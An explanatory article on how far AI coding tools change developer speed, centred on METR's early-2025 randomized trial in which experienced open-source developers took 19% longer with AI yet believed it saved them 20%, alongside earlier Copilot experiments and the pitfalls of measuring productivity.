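# Developers' misjudgment of how much AI speeds up their coding

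## What a coding speedup is and how it is measured

In an experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete programming tasks when they could use artificial intelligence (AI) than when they could not. Afterward, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report both figures in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a trial with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The slowdown was measured on the tools, people and projects of that spring, and AI coding tools are far stronger now. The finding about misjudgment is less outdated. The developers had used the tools for many hours and still got both the direction and the size of the effect wrong. Much of what people believe today about how AI affects their own speed is based on the same kind of judgment.

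The researchers work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter"), a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether the companies building them are on track to lose control of them. METR is funded mostly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It is interested in programmers because it worries that AI could speed up AI research. AI companies write code to build their models, so tools that make programmers much faster could help those companies build the next tools sooner, and those would make programmers faster still. Becker and colleagues told the developers they recruited that they wanted to know when such a feedback loop might start. METR called tracking this acceleration "a top priority" in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and has since published an assessment of the acceleration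 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as of October 2026.

### The tools and the work

Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code while the developer types. For example, a developer who begins a function called "add two numbers", with inputs a and b, gets the suggestion "return a + b" and can accept it or keep typing. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT in a web browser, answers a request in text, and the developer copies the code into the project by hand. A coding agent works directly in the project. It searches and edits files, runs commands, tests its code and tries again, often through many steps without human input. Developers in the 2025 trial mostly used AI through Cursor, a code editor that offers all three. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spread among open-source developers later that year.

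Open-source software is code that anyone may read and offer to improve. Work on it usually starts from an issue, a note that describes a bug or a missing feature. A developer with a solution submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shared code. Another developer reviews the change by reading it, testing it and perhaps asking for corrections. When both are satisfied, one of them merges it into the project.

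Code that runs may still need work before a project will accept it, so Becker and colleagues counted all active work until a change was ready to merge, including corrections after review. A developer who worked on an issue for two and a half hours over a week, waited three days for a reviewer and then made corrections for 20 minutes would be counted as spending two hours and 50 minutes.

### Minutes and speed factors

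The change in completion time is the percentage by which a task takes more (+) or less (−) time when the developer is allowed, but not required, to use AI, as in the 2025 trial. The speed factor is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so 2× means the task takes half as long. The speed factor equals 1 / (1 + the change in completion time).

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers in the trial in effect predicted beforehand that it would take 76 minutes with AI. Afterwards, they estimated that it had taken 80 minutes. The measured time was 119 minutes.

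| | Time with AI | Change in completion time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast beforehand | 76 minutes | −24% | 1.32× |
| Belief afterwards | 80 minutes | −20% | 1.25× |
| Measured | 119 minutes | +19% | 0.84× |

The perception gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the change in completion time that developers believe occurred and the change that researchers measure. If the believed change is −20% and the measured change is +19%, the gap is 39 points, or 39 minutes on this task.

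The word "faster" can describe either a reduction in time or an increase in speed, which causes much confusion. A developer who finishes a 100-minute task in 80 minutes saves 20% of the time but works 25% faster. One who takes 119 minutes spends 19% more time and works at a 16% lower speed. Becker and colleagues report changes in time but call them speedup and slowdown, which they acknowledge is "a mild abuse of language" because those terms properly refer to rates. The distinction matters little for small effects, but the two measures diverge for large ones. Working at twice the speed cuts time by 50% and working at 10 times the speed cuts it by 90%, but doubling speed again, to 20 times the original, only increases the reduction to 95%.

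Averaging speed factors can give a different result from averaging times. Suppose one developer works at 2× with AI and another at 0.5×. Their average speed factor is 1.25, which looks like a gain. But they need 50 and 200 minutes for the 100-minute task, an average of 125, which is a loss. This affects the belief figure, because the survey at the end of the trial asked for a speed factor (2 for twice as fast, 0.5 for twice as slow), while the published result is a change in time. The −20% therefore depends to some degree on whether one converts the speed factors to changes in time before or after averaging them.

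Coding agents make time harder to measure because a developer can walk away while the agent runs. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), which compares an agent with a copilot (an assistant that needs the user's attention throughout), timed the whole session for the copilot but only the writing of instructions for the agent. Both choices are defensible. But if an agent runs for 50 minutes on the 100-minute task, and the developer spends ten of those minutes writing instructions, the speed factor is 2 when the whole run is counted and 10 when only the instructions are. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on what the developer did with the other 40 minutes.

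### Why developers cannot see their own speedup

To know how much AI changed their speed on a task, developers would need two durations, one with AI and one without. They can observe only one, and repeating the task doesn't provide the other, because by then they know where the bug is and how to fix it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it also arises when measuring the effects of headache pills or job training.

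A developer who reports that AI saved an hour has therefore compared a remembered duration with an imagined one. The durations people log as they work seem fairly accurate. Developers in the 2025 trial logged their own minutes, and Becker and colleagues checked these against the length of the screen recordings for tasks where the recordings were usable. The recordings showed a change of +25%, and the logs of the same tasks showed +24%. The error is therefore more likely to come from the imagined duration, although someone looking back over weeks of work may well misremember the real durations too.

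### What each kind of evidence can show

A randomized controlled trial deals with the missing duration by comparing average times across many tasks. Researchers randomly choose whether AI is available for each task or each person. With enough tasks, the two groups are alike on average in difficulty and everything else, including things nobody thought to record, so a difference in average time comes either from AI or from luck. Because the result is an average, it doesn't show whether AI helped a particular developer with a particular bug.

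A confidence interval accounts for chance by giving the range of effect sizes that the data leave plausible. For the 2025 trial, METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of +2% to +39%, or 102 to 139 minutes on the 100-minute task. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect. The interval is slightly lopsided around +19% because the researchers calculate it on the logarithms of the times and then convert back. Its lower end is close to zero, so the true slowdown may have been trivial, but the −20% that the developers believed in is far outside the interval. The trial is therefore better evidence that they overestimated how much AI helped them than that AI slowed them down by much.

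An interval of this kind accounts only for chance, not for selection effects, which distort a result when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. If AI halves the time for five of ten 100-minute tasks and does nothing for the other five, the true change over all ten is −25%. But if developers leave out the five tasks that AI speeds up because they would hate to do them by hand, the trial finds a change of 0%, and adding more tasks of the same sort only narrows the interval around the wrong number. Something similar happened in METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

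Trials are also slow and expensive. Becker and colleagues paid developers $150 an hour. METR (2026) notes in a report on a survey of technical workers that the cost may rise as work without AI takes longer relative to work with it.

Records of ordinary work are cheaper and cover far more people. Researchers count merged pull requests, lines of code or keystrokes, and compare developers who use AI with those who do not, or the same developers before and after. But these counts can rise without any gain in productivity, for example when the same function takes up more lines or one pull request is split into three. *Evolving with AI* (2026) measured typed characters, which rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users, and 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI had raised their productivity. Both results suggest a benefit, but neither measures time saved, and more typing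 is a doubtful sign of help from tools that are meant to do the typing. Pull requests are a better proxy, but the estimates vary widely. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of developers at Microsoft, cites earlier work in which the increase in merged pull requests ranged from a few percent to over 60%.

Coding agents' logs allow a more direct estimate. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its own staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI. Dividing that estimate by the time the staff actually spent gives a speed factor. But the logs contain only the work that people chose to do with AI. A researcher who codes with an agent for four hours at 4× and spends four more in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5× for the whole day.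 The logs also include tasks that nobody would have bothered with before AI made them quick, a shift known as task substitution.

Self-report, a person's own estimate of the effect, is the cheapest method. A survey can cover people whom no trial could recruit and ask about things that logs don't record. But the answers depend on the imagined duration, and nobody knows how large the resulting error usually is. In May 2026 the 2025 trial was, as far as METR knew, the only study that had measured belief and effect in the same people on the same scale. Its 39-point gap comes from 16 developers using the tools of one spring, so it would be a mistake to subtract that amount from every survey answer since. The gap is still a reason to be suspicious of self-reports, and METR has acted on it. When METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, it judged that the company's survey of model use was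 little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing, and partly because METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored automatically, on which the AI works alone. Anyone can repeat it, and it is useful for comparing models, but it yields no speed factor because no developer takes part. The tasks tend to be self-contained, with tests that decide what counts as correct, while code in real projects has to meet other standards too. When METR tried an agent on a small set of tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. A benchmark score doesn't include the time a developer would need to bring such code up to standard.

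Methods this different can be expected to produce different results. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, self-reported and vendor-published gains are the largest and independently measured effects the smallest, with roughly 70 percentage points between the extremes. The review goes too far in attributing the gap between Anthropic's survey of its own staff and METR's trial to the method of measurement alone. Its reason is that both involved comparable models, but the people and the code differed as well. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), which covers 45 papers and reports, more cautiously concludes that the effects are often positive, but that how positive they look depends on how researchers measure and report them.

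Some results that seem to conflict measure different quantities. *Vibe Coding* gives the example of an earlier field experiment, in which developers with AI completed 26% more pull requests, and METR's study, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI. Both can be true even of the same person, who might finish more pull requests in a week while each piece of work takes longer, by working more hours or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

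## What early studies had found, 2022 to 2024

The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Most experiments published by then had found a gain, and the economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for forecasts also expected one. These experiments mainly tested autocomplete, which is far simpler than today's agents.

### The web server experiment

The most influential number came from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that hosts much of the world's open-source code and sells Copilot, the first widely used AI autocomplete tool. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 freelance programmers through the website Upwork in May and June 2022, just before Copilot became generally available. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub. The researchers randomly gave 45 of the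 programmers access to Copilot and a one-minute video about it. The other 50 worked without it but could search the web as usual.

Every participant had to write a small web server in JavaScript. The program only had to read a request as text and return the correct reply as text, without using a network. The clock started when a participant opened the assignment and stopped when the code first passed all 12 automatic tests, which participants could read. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

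Thirty-five people in each group finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, so the Copilot group took 56% less time, or was 2.3× as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%, or from about 1.3× to 9× as fast. This is good evidence that Copilot helped with this task, but how much it helped remains very uncertain. The averages leave out people who didn't finish, who were more common without Copilot (15 of 50) than with it (10 of 45). If they were mostly slow workers, the true reduction was larger than 56%.

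Peng and colleagues also asked the freelancers to estimate Copilot's effect on their productivity. Those who had used it estimated how much it had helped, and the others watched a short demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped. Both groups said 35% on average. If they meant 35% less time, they underestimated the measured effect by 21 percentage points, the opposite of the error found in 2025. It is also odd that both groups gave the same answer when only one had used the tool. The freelancers who had used Copilot may have based their estimates more on what they expected of such a tool than on the hour or so they had spent with it.

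The 55% figure spread widely and is the most repeated productivity number in the corpus behind *Vibe Coding*. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, used it as a starting point. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (February 2025) still listed a 55% gain, alongside a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group finished tasks 42% faster. A developer who followed the field at all would have seen numbers like these many times before METR's trial.

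### Experiments inside companies

In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues wanted a task closer to ordinary work at Google, their employer. In the summer of 2024 they asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a service that records messages from a made-up product. The engineers started from ten files and 474 lines of code they had not seen before. Half of them, chosen at random, switched on three AI features: autocomplete, a paste function that adapts code to its new surroundings, and a box for requesting changes in plain language. The other half switched these features off.

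The engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took. After adjusting for differences between the engineers, such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues put their best estimate at a 21% reduction. They write that AI "significantly shortened" the time, but only the unadjusted difference passes the usual test of statistical significance. The adjusted estimate's 95% interval runs from about a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the data are still compatible with a very small slowdown.

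*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) used company records instead of setting developers a task. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer had given Copilot to randomly chosen developers in 2022 and 2023, while deciding how widely to adopt it, and they shared the resulting data. This field experiment produced the figure of 26% more pull requests, and a draft of the paper was already circulating in 2024.

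Many of the chosen developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two more emails, months later, raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing developers who received an offer with those who didn't would therefore mostly compare non-users with non-users. Cui and colleagues correct for this by dividing the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in their rates of use. If an offer raises a group's output by 10%, and 40% of the group accept it, the effect on those who accepted is 25%.

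Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests per week by an estimated 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points (a 95% interval from about +6% to +46%). Of the three companies, only Microsoft has a result clearly above zero on its own (+27%). The estimates for Accenture (+18%) and the manufacturer (+54%) are too noisy to interpret separately. A second trial at Accenture was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its very rough estimate was −39%, and including it would lower the overall figure to +21%. The gain is modest in absolute terms. Microsoft's developers had been completing 0.86 pull requests a week, so 27% more is about one extra per month.

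The fourth study comes from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and has the weakest design. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared 335 programmers in two departments that received the company's coding model, CodeFuse, in September 2023 with 884 programmers in departments that had not heard of it. The company did not assign the model at random, so the researchers matched CodeFuse users with programmers of similar rank, experience and earlier output, and compared how the two groups' output changed. Matching can't remove the effects of other events in those two departments that autumn, such as a big deadline.

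Lines of code rose by 55% relative to the matched programmers. (This is a difference in logarithms, which approximates a percentage only when it is small. The exact conversion gives 73%.) Among programmers with up to a year's experience the increase was 67%, while the more experienced ones, who also used the model less, showed no statistically significant change. Gambacorta and colleagues call their result "qualitatively similar" to the Copilot experiment's 56%, but that experiment measured minutes rather than lines of code, so the closeness of the two figures means very little.

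| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Time to write a small web server | −56% | −89% to −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Time to add a logging service | −21% | −40% to +3% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Pull requests per week | +26% | +6% to +46% (from the standard error) |
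| Gambacorta and colleagues | 1,219 programmers at Ant Group | Lines of code | +55% | None stated |

The Google result and the pull request result are closer than they look in the table. If developers work the same hours and their pull requests stay the same size, completing 26% more of them per week means spending 21% less time on each.

### Set tasks and inflated counts

Giving everyone the same task makes their times easy to compare, but the result may not hold for other tasks. The interval around the 56% accounts for chance in which freelancers were assigned to each group, but not for how the result might vary with the program, since everyone wrote a web server. That task suited Copilot well, because small web servers are a common exercise and Copilot's model was trained on a huge amount of public code. The instructions were also complete, the tests showed when the work was done, and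 no reviewer had to accept the result. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they examined neither large collaborative projects nor code quality.

Google's task was harder and used the company's real tools, but it also had a definite end. The engineers were working in unfamiliar code, where AI suggestions probably help more than in projects developers have maintained for years, like those in METR's study.

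Studies that use company records avoid made-up tasks, but AI can inflate what the records count. In the three field experiments, pull requests rose by 26%, commits (the smaller saved steps that lead up to a pull request) by 14%, which could be due to chance, and builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) by 38%. The extra builds could mean more work, but Cui and colleagues raise the possibility that developers were accepting Copilot's suggestions and then building the program to see whether it broke. At Accenture, the number of builds nearly doubled while the share that succeeded fell by 17%.

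The number of pull requests is harder to inflate, since a colleague normally has to approve each one. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of pull requests fairly stable. At Microsoft, the approval rate went up by about 10% with Copilot, which would be surprising if developers had been submitting filler. This seems a reasonable defense of counting pull requests to study an autocomplete tool over a few months, but it is much weaker for later company records, when agents write entire pull requests.

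Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity, because a programmer who removes 500 redundant lines counts as having produced negative output. At Ant Group, lines that came directly from CodeFuse account for only 11 to 18 percentage points of the 55% increase in lines of code. Gambacorta and colleagues attribute the rest to time that the model freed for other programming. They may be right, but the same increase would also have appeared if programmers had started writing longer code.

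### Liking the tool and being faster with it

One of the earliest experiments with Copilot found no clear gain in speed. In *Expectation vs. Experience*, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) gave 24 people, nearly all students, two short Python tasks each, such as deleting two columns from a data file. Each person did one task with Copilot and the other with IntelliSense, an older autocomplete tool that suggests only the next word or symbol.

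Finished tasks took an average of 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. That is 10% less time with Copilot, but if Copilot made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Five people failed to finish with Copilot and two with IntelliSense, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. Three of the five who failed with Copilot got lost trying to debug incorrect code it had supplied.

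Even so, 19 of the 24 preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. They liked having a starting point and not having to search the web. Half of them also said that its code was hard to understand or change. The study suggests that people can strongly prefer a tool without a measurable time saving. It is poor evidence that Copilot didn't save time, because with so few participants, Vaithilingam and colleagues could easily have missed a real gain.

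Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues at GitHub looked in usage records for signs of how productive developers felt. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), they emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and matched 2,047 responses to those users' usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, including "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", and the researchers averaged the ratings into a single score.

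The best predictor of this score was the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that a user accepted. The correlation was 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so acceptance rate accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The researchers also tracked what happened to suggestions after users accepted them, reasoning that someone who accepts code and then deletes it loses time at both steps. To their surprise, this predicted the score less well, and the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes had zero correlation with it.

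Ziegler and colleagues explain this by saying that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. Alternatively, developers may feel productive when the code appears and give little weight to the repairs that follow. The correlations fit both explanations, but the second would lead developers to overestimate how much time they save.

The paper warns that developers who feel more productive are not necessarily more productive, and cites the 24-participant experiment as an example. It also points out that a company could raise the acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves one after the other, with little or no benefit to anyone. A year later, *Sea Change in Software Development* nevertheless described the 30% of suggestions that users accepted as "representing real productivity gains".

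### How the choice of measure shapes the result

By 2026 there were enough studies to check whether this confusion had affected the literature as a whole. The systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* identified 187 measures of productivity or related concepts, although a typical paper used about five. It collected 167 results from the 27 papers that studied productivity explicitly. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. The gap was larger between loosely reported tendencies, which were 81% positive, and statistically tested results, which were 54% positive.

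These figures count only the direction of each result, so a gain of 2% counts as much as one of 50%. Many of the results also come from the same papers, and the reviewers call their statistical comparisons exploratory. Part of the difference may come from how surveys word their questions. Someone who disagrees that AI has improved their productivity may mean that it had no effect or that it made them less productive. Still, more than half of the objective results were positive, so the optimism of early 2025 was partly based on measurements.

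Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, reviewed 35 user surveys, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. Productivity was the benefit users perceived most often, but most of the surveys covered a short period and asked about immediate productivity or a single kind of task. Those surveys would not show whether AI-written code takes more effort to maintain a year later.

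*Vibe Coding*, which is not a systematic review, adds that the effects shrink as researchers measure more broadly, from 56% on one small program to 26% in company records and then to METR's slowdown. It suggests that the gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse in mature projects, though no study it covers was designed to test this. The web server experiment and METR's trial fit this idea. The field experiments fit it less well, because developers at companies like Microsoft completed more pull requests with Copilot even though they presumably spend much of their time on existing software.

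## The METR trial of early 2025

METR designed its trial to avoid the made-up tasks and the counts that AI can inflate, both of which weakened the earlier experiments. The developers worked on their own projects and wrote down each task before anyone knew whether they would be allowed to use AI for it. Becker and colleagues then measured only how long the listed tasks took.

### From the to-do list to the merged change

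METR looked for developers among its own contacts, on Reddit and among contributors to popular GitHub projects. Fifty-one people filled in a form, and METR kept those who had a long record on a large project and time to take part. It later dropped three of them, two because their projects had paused and one for widespread cheating, and left their tasks out of the results.

The 16 who remained had typically been software engineers for more than a decade. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, more than half its lifetime, and had made 1,500 commits to it. The projects included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and the main compiler for the Haskell programming language. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and most had strict standards for accepting contributions.

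Each developer listed real issues to work on, where possible breaking up any that would take more than about two hours. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take without AI and how long it would take if they used AI as well as they could. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for it.

One issue came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function counted the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A coin flip assigned the issue to be done without AI, and the developer finished it in 24 minutes, with no corrections after review.

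When the coin flip allowed AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. When it didn't, they couldn't use any generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but they could still use a search engine. Most worked in Cursor Pro, which METR paid for, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models available in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the tasks. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), an article based on early access to the study and questions to its authors, reports that Claude Code and Codex were so new that none of the participants had adopted them.

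A 30-minute call at the start included training in Cursor. To pass, developers had to get Cursor's agent to change a file in their own project, then accept the change and undo it. METR sometimes emailed them tips after watching their screen recordings.

METR's labelers found that developers used AI in three of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed. In 44 recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers did not use it about one time in six. Both behaviors make the two conditions more alike, so they would tend to hide an effect of AI, whether it sped developers up or slowed them down.

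After each task, developers reported how long they had spent on it before and after review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, averaging two hours per task. METR paid them $150 an hour, or about $74,000 in total, which helps explain why the trial wasn't larger.

### Why a difference of 34% became 19%

The trial estimates the change in completion time, which Becker and colleagues call S:

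S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

E stands for the expected, or average, time.

The simplest way to estimate S is to divide the average time of the 136 tasks with AI allowed by the average time of the other 110, which gives +34%. But the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly longer. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time, so it doesn't suggest a problem with the randomization. Still, the AI group should take about 9% longer even if AI has no effect. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for this gives about 1.22, or +22%.

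The published estimate makes this correction task by task, with a regression on the logarithms of the times:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the task was randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 if it wasn't. α and δ describe how actual times relate to forecasts. If δ is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long. β is the average difference in log time between a task with AI and a task without it that had the same forecast. The last term, ε, stands for everything else that made a task longer or shorter than expected.

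AI adds β to the logarithm of the time, which multiplies the time itself by e^β, so S equals e^β − 1. The published +19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

Logarithms suit these data because a few tasks took much longer than forecast. One participant expected to fix a speed problem in a test suite in half an hour and spent more than four hours on it, with AI allowed. That one task counts as much as several ordinary ones in a plain average, and taking logarithms greatly reduces its influence. This is probably why the estimate falls a little further, from +22% to +19%, although Becker and colleagues mention only the difference in difficulty.

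This adjustment is sound, even though it was made after the fact. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so having AI can't have influenced the forecasts. The adjustment also makes the surprising result smaller. Three other regressions that adjusted for different things produced similar estimates.

### What the developers and the experts expected

While the trial was still running, METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them at leading AI companies, to predict its result. It gave them a description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. METR offered most of them up to $50 for accuracy, and about a third up to $100. The payment shrank with the square of the error in the predicted speed factor, so someone who guessed 1.6× when the measured figure was 0.84× would have earned about $21 of the $50.

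| Who | When | Change in completion time | Distance from the measured +19% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | During the trial | −39% | 58 points |
| 54 machine-learning experts | During the trial | −38% | 57 points |
| 16 developers | Before each task | −24% | 43 points |
| 16 developers | After the trial | −20% | 39 points |

The developers' forecast was closer to the measured result than the experts' forecasts, perhaps because the developers knew their own projects. They learned very little from doing the tasks. Their estimate moved four points in the right direction, but it would have had to move 43 to match the measurement.

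The forecasts and the later estimate were collected differently. Developers forecast each task separately, in minutes. The later estimate comes from a single exit survey question about all their tasks at once, and Becker and colleagues gave more weight to the answers of developers who had completed more tasks. METR held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers were recalling work they had finished weeks earlier.

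The correlation between the developers' forecasts and the actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for tasks without it. *Are developers finally out of a job*, by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht (2025), concludes from the study that even experts aren't great at predicting how long tasks will take. That is fair, since correlations of this size mean that the forecasts account for only 35% to 41% of the variation in the times. But programming tasks are often unpredictable, and the developers clearly had a good idea of which ones would be long.

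A correlation can't show an error that affects every forecast in the same proportion. If a developer forecasts 30, 60 and 90 minutes for three tasks, and they take 60, 120 and 180, the correlation is 1 even though every task took twice as long as expected. Something similar happened with the effect of AI, which the developers misjudged even though they ranked their tasks reasonably well by length.

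The developers had some idea of where AI would help most. Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by how much time the developer had expected AI to save. AI caused no slowdown on tasks where the expected saving was a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank. So a developer could have judged fairly well which tasks were best for AI and still have been wrong about whether it saved time on the rest. The subgroups are small, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison of this kind.

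### Sixteen people and an interval that starts near zero

The most common complaint about the trial was its size. A reader commenting under *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, an online discussion of the study, wanted it repeated on a larger scale before drawing conclusions, since it had "just 16" developers. Recht objects to calling it a randomized controlled trial because it had no control group, and all 16 developers worked both with AI and without it.

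METR randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each of the 246 tasks, so the same developers worked under both conditions. This is mostly an advantage. A fast developer contributes quickly finished tasks to both groups, so differences in skill largely cancel out. If METR had instead given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one unusually quick person could have changed the result.

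Sixteen people can't represent developers in general, and their tasks are unevenly spread. Six of them supplied 130 of the 246 tasks, and one supplied only two. When the effect of AI is estimated separately for each developer, 12 of the 16 were slower with it, which offers some reassurance that the average doesn't depend on one or two bad experiences. These individual estimates are very rough, since nobody completed more than 28 tasks.

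The 95% interval runs from +2% to +39%. This implies that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time, so the result narrowly passes the usual test for statistical significance. The interval treats the tasks as the main source of chance variation, but the results also depend on which developers happened to take part. Becker and colleagues tried several methods that account for this. Most gave a similar interval, but one that repeatedly resampled developers, and then their tasks, gave a somewhat wider one. Because the original interval starts at +2%, even a slightly wider one could include zero.

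In a post about how it had presented the study, METR (2025) called the finding that people are bad at estimating their speedup "much more robust" than the slowdown itself. It considered putting "Developers Overestimate Speedup" on the main chart but decided against it because that would have played down the slowdown it had measured.

Recht also objects, more technically, that the error bars depend on a model nobody should believe. As he reads it, the regression assumes that AI has the same effect on everyone, that the leftover term ε varies equally for all tasks, and that one task's ε is independent of another's. He is partly right. Random assignment makes β a fair estimate of the average effect even if AI helps some people and hinders others, and Becker and colleagues used standard errors that allow the variation to differ between tasks. The independence of the tasks is harder to defend.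 Converting β to S also requires an assumption, because if AI makes times more erratic as well as longer, +19% is no longer exactly the ratio of the two averages.

Recht would have preferred a simple report of the average and spread of the times in each condition. Comparing those averages gives the +34%, so his approach would have made the headline more dramatic. He also asked METR to release the data, and METR has made the full dataset public.

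### Order, unfinished tasks and other ways to go wrong

Developers could do their tasks in any order after the coin flips. Recht points out that people tire over a run of tasks and get better with a new tool, so how long a task takes depends on when they do it as well as on whether they have AI. If developers tended to do the tasks without AI while they were fresh, AI would look slower than it was. No participant reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues didn't see everyone's whole working day and say they can't rule it out.

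If AI really cut the developers' time by 20%, as they believed, the order of work would have had to make the AI tasks take 49% longer to produce the 19% slowdown that the trial measured (1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49). Tiredness is unlikely to have had so large an effect over weeks of work that the developers scheduled for themselves. A bias of a few percent is more plausible, and it could be enough to make AI appear to cause a small slowdown when it had no effect.

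The trial couldn't be blinded, so developers knew which condition they were in. Newman raises the possibility that they worked extra hard without AI to beat it. He would expect this effect to fade as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight AI tasks of each developer. This makes an early burst of extra effort an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out a steady effort to compete with the AI.

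Developers may also have used AI too much because the study was about AI. Several told METR they sometimes had. By Newman's count, developers said they were using AI as they normally do on only 70 of the 246 tasks. On the others, they were experimenting with it (119 tasks) or using it as much as possible (57). The normal users were slowed down less, though AI didn't speed them up either. Some of the 19% slowdown may come from taking part in an experiment, but these groups are too small to tell how much.

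The self-reported times agreed closely with the screen recordings, which makes self-reporting less of a concern. A bigger problem was that 27 tasks had not gone through review by the end of the trial. For these, Becker and colleagues used the average correction time for the same condition, which was nine minutes without AI and 15 with it. They then tried extreme values, assigning an hour to unreviewed tasks in one condition and zero to those in the other. The estimate moved only to +14% or +23%, depending on which condition was assigned the hour.

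Unfinished tasks could also have made AI look slow. If developers gave up on hard tasks when they couldn't use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier. Participants had promised to complete every task, but they left 13 unfinished, seven without AI and six with it. Those numbers are small and nearly equal, and among developers who finished all their tasks, the change in completion time was +21%.

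They set aside another 24 tasks on purpose. The most common reason, given for 11 of them, was that the task had turned out to be too hard. Others had become irrelevant, or someone else had already done the work. Developers said that the rule on AI had not influenced these decisions, and METR reviewed the tasks and agreed. Some doubt remains, because a developer who found a task too hard may not know whether it would have seemed easier with AI.

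Another commenter under *On METR's AI Coding RCT* thought that hourly pay had tempted developers to let the AI run and take their time. Becker and colleagues had considered paying per completed task, but they feared that developers would split up their work or lower their standards, and they expected hourly pay to make little difference. Since the rate was the same with and without AI, it could have caused a slowdown only if AI made it easier to dawdle. This is possible, and the recordings show that developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they had AI. The trial used only one pay scheme, so it can't settle the question. But dawdling for money wouldn't explain why the developers thought AI had made them faster.

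There is little evidence that developers took longer with AI because they did more work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, but the difference isn't statistically significant, and the researchers told Newman that automatically generated files make line counts vary wildly. When the researchers read through the changes, they saw at most a slight tendency toward more tests and comments with AI. The slowdown was also smaller for developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks, though it should have been largest for them if more ambitious work were the cause.

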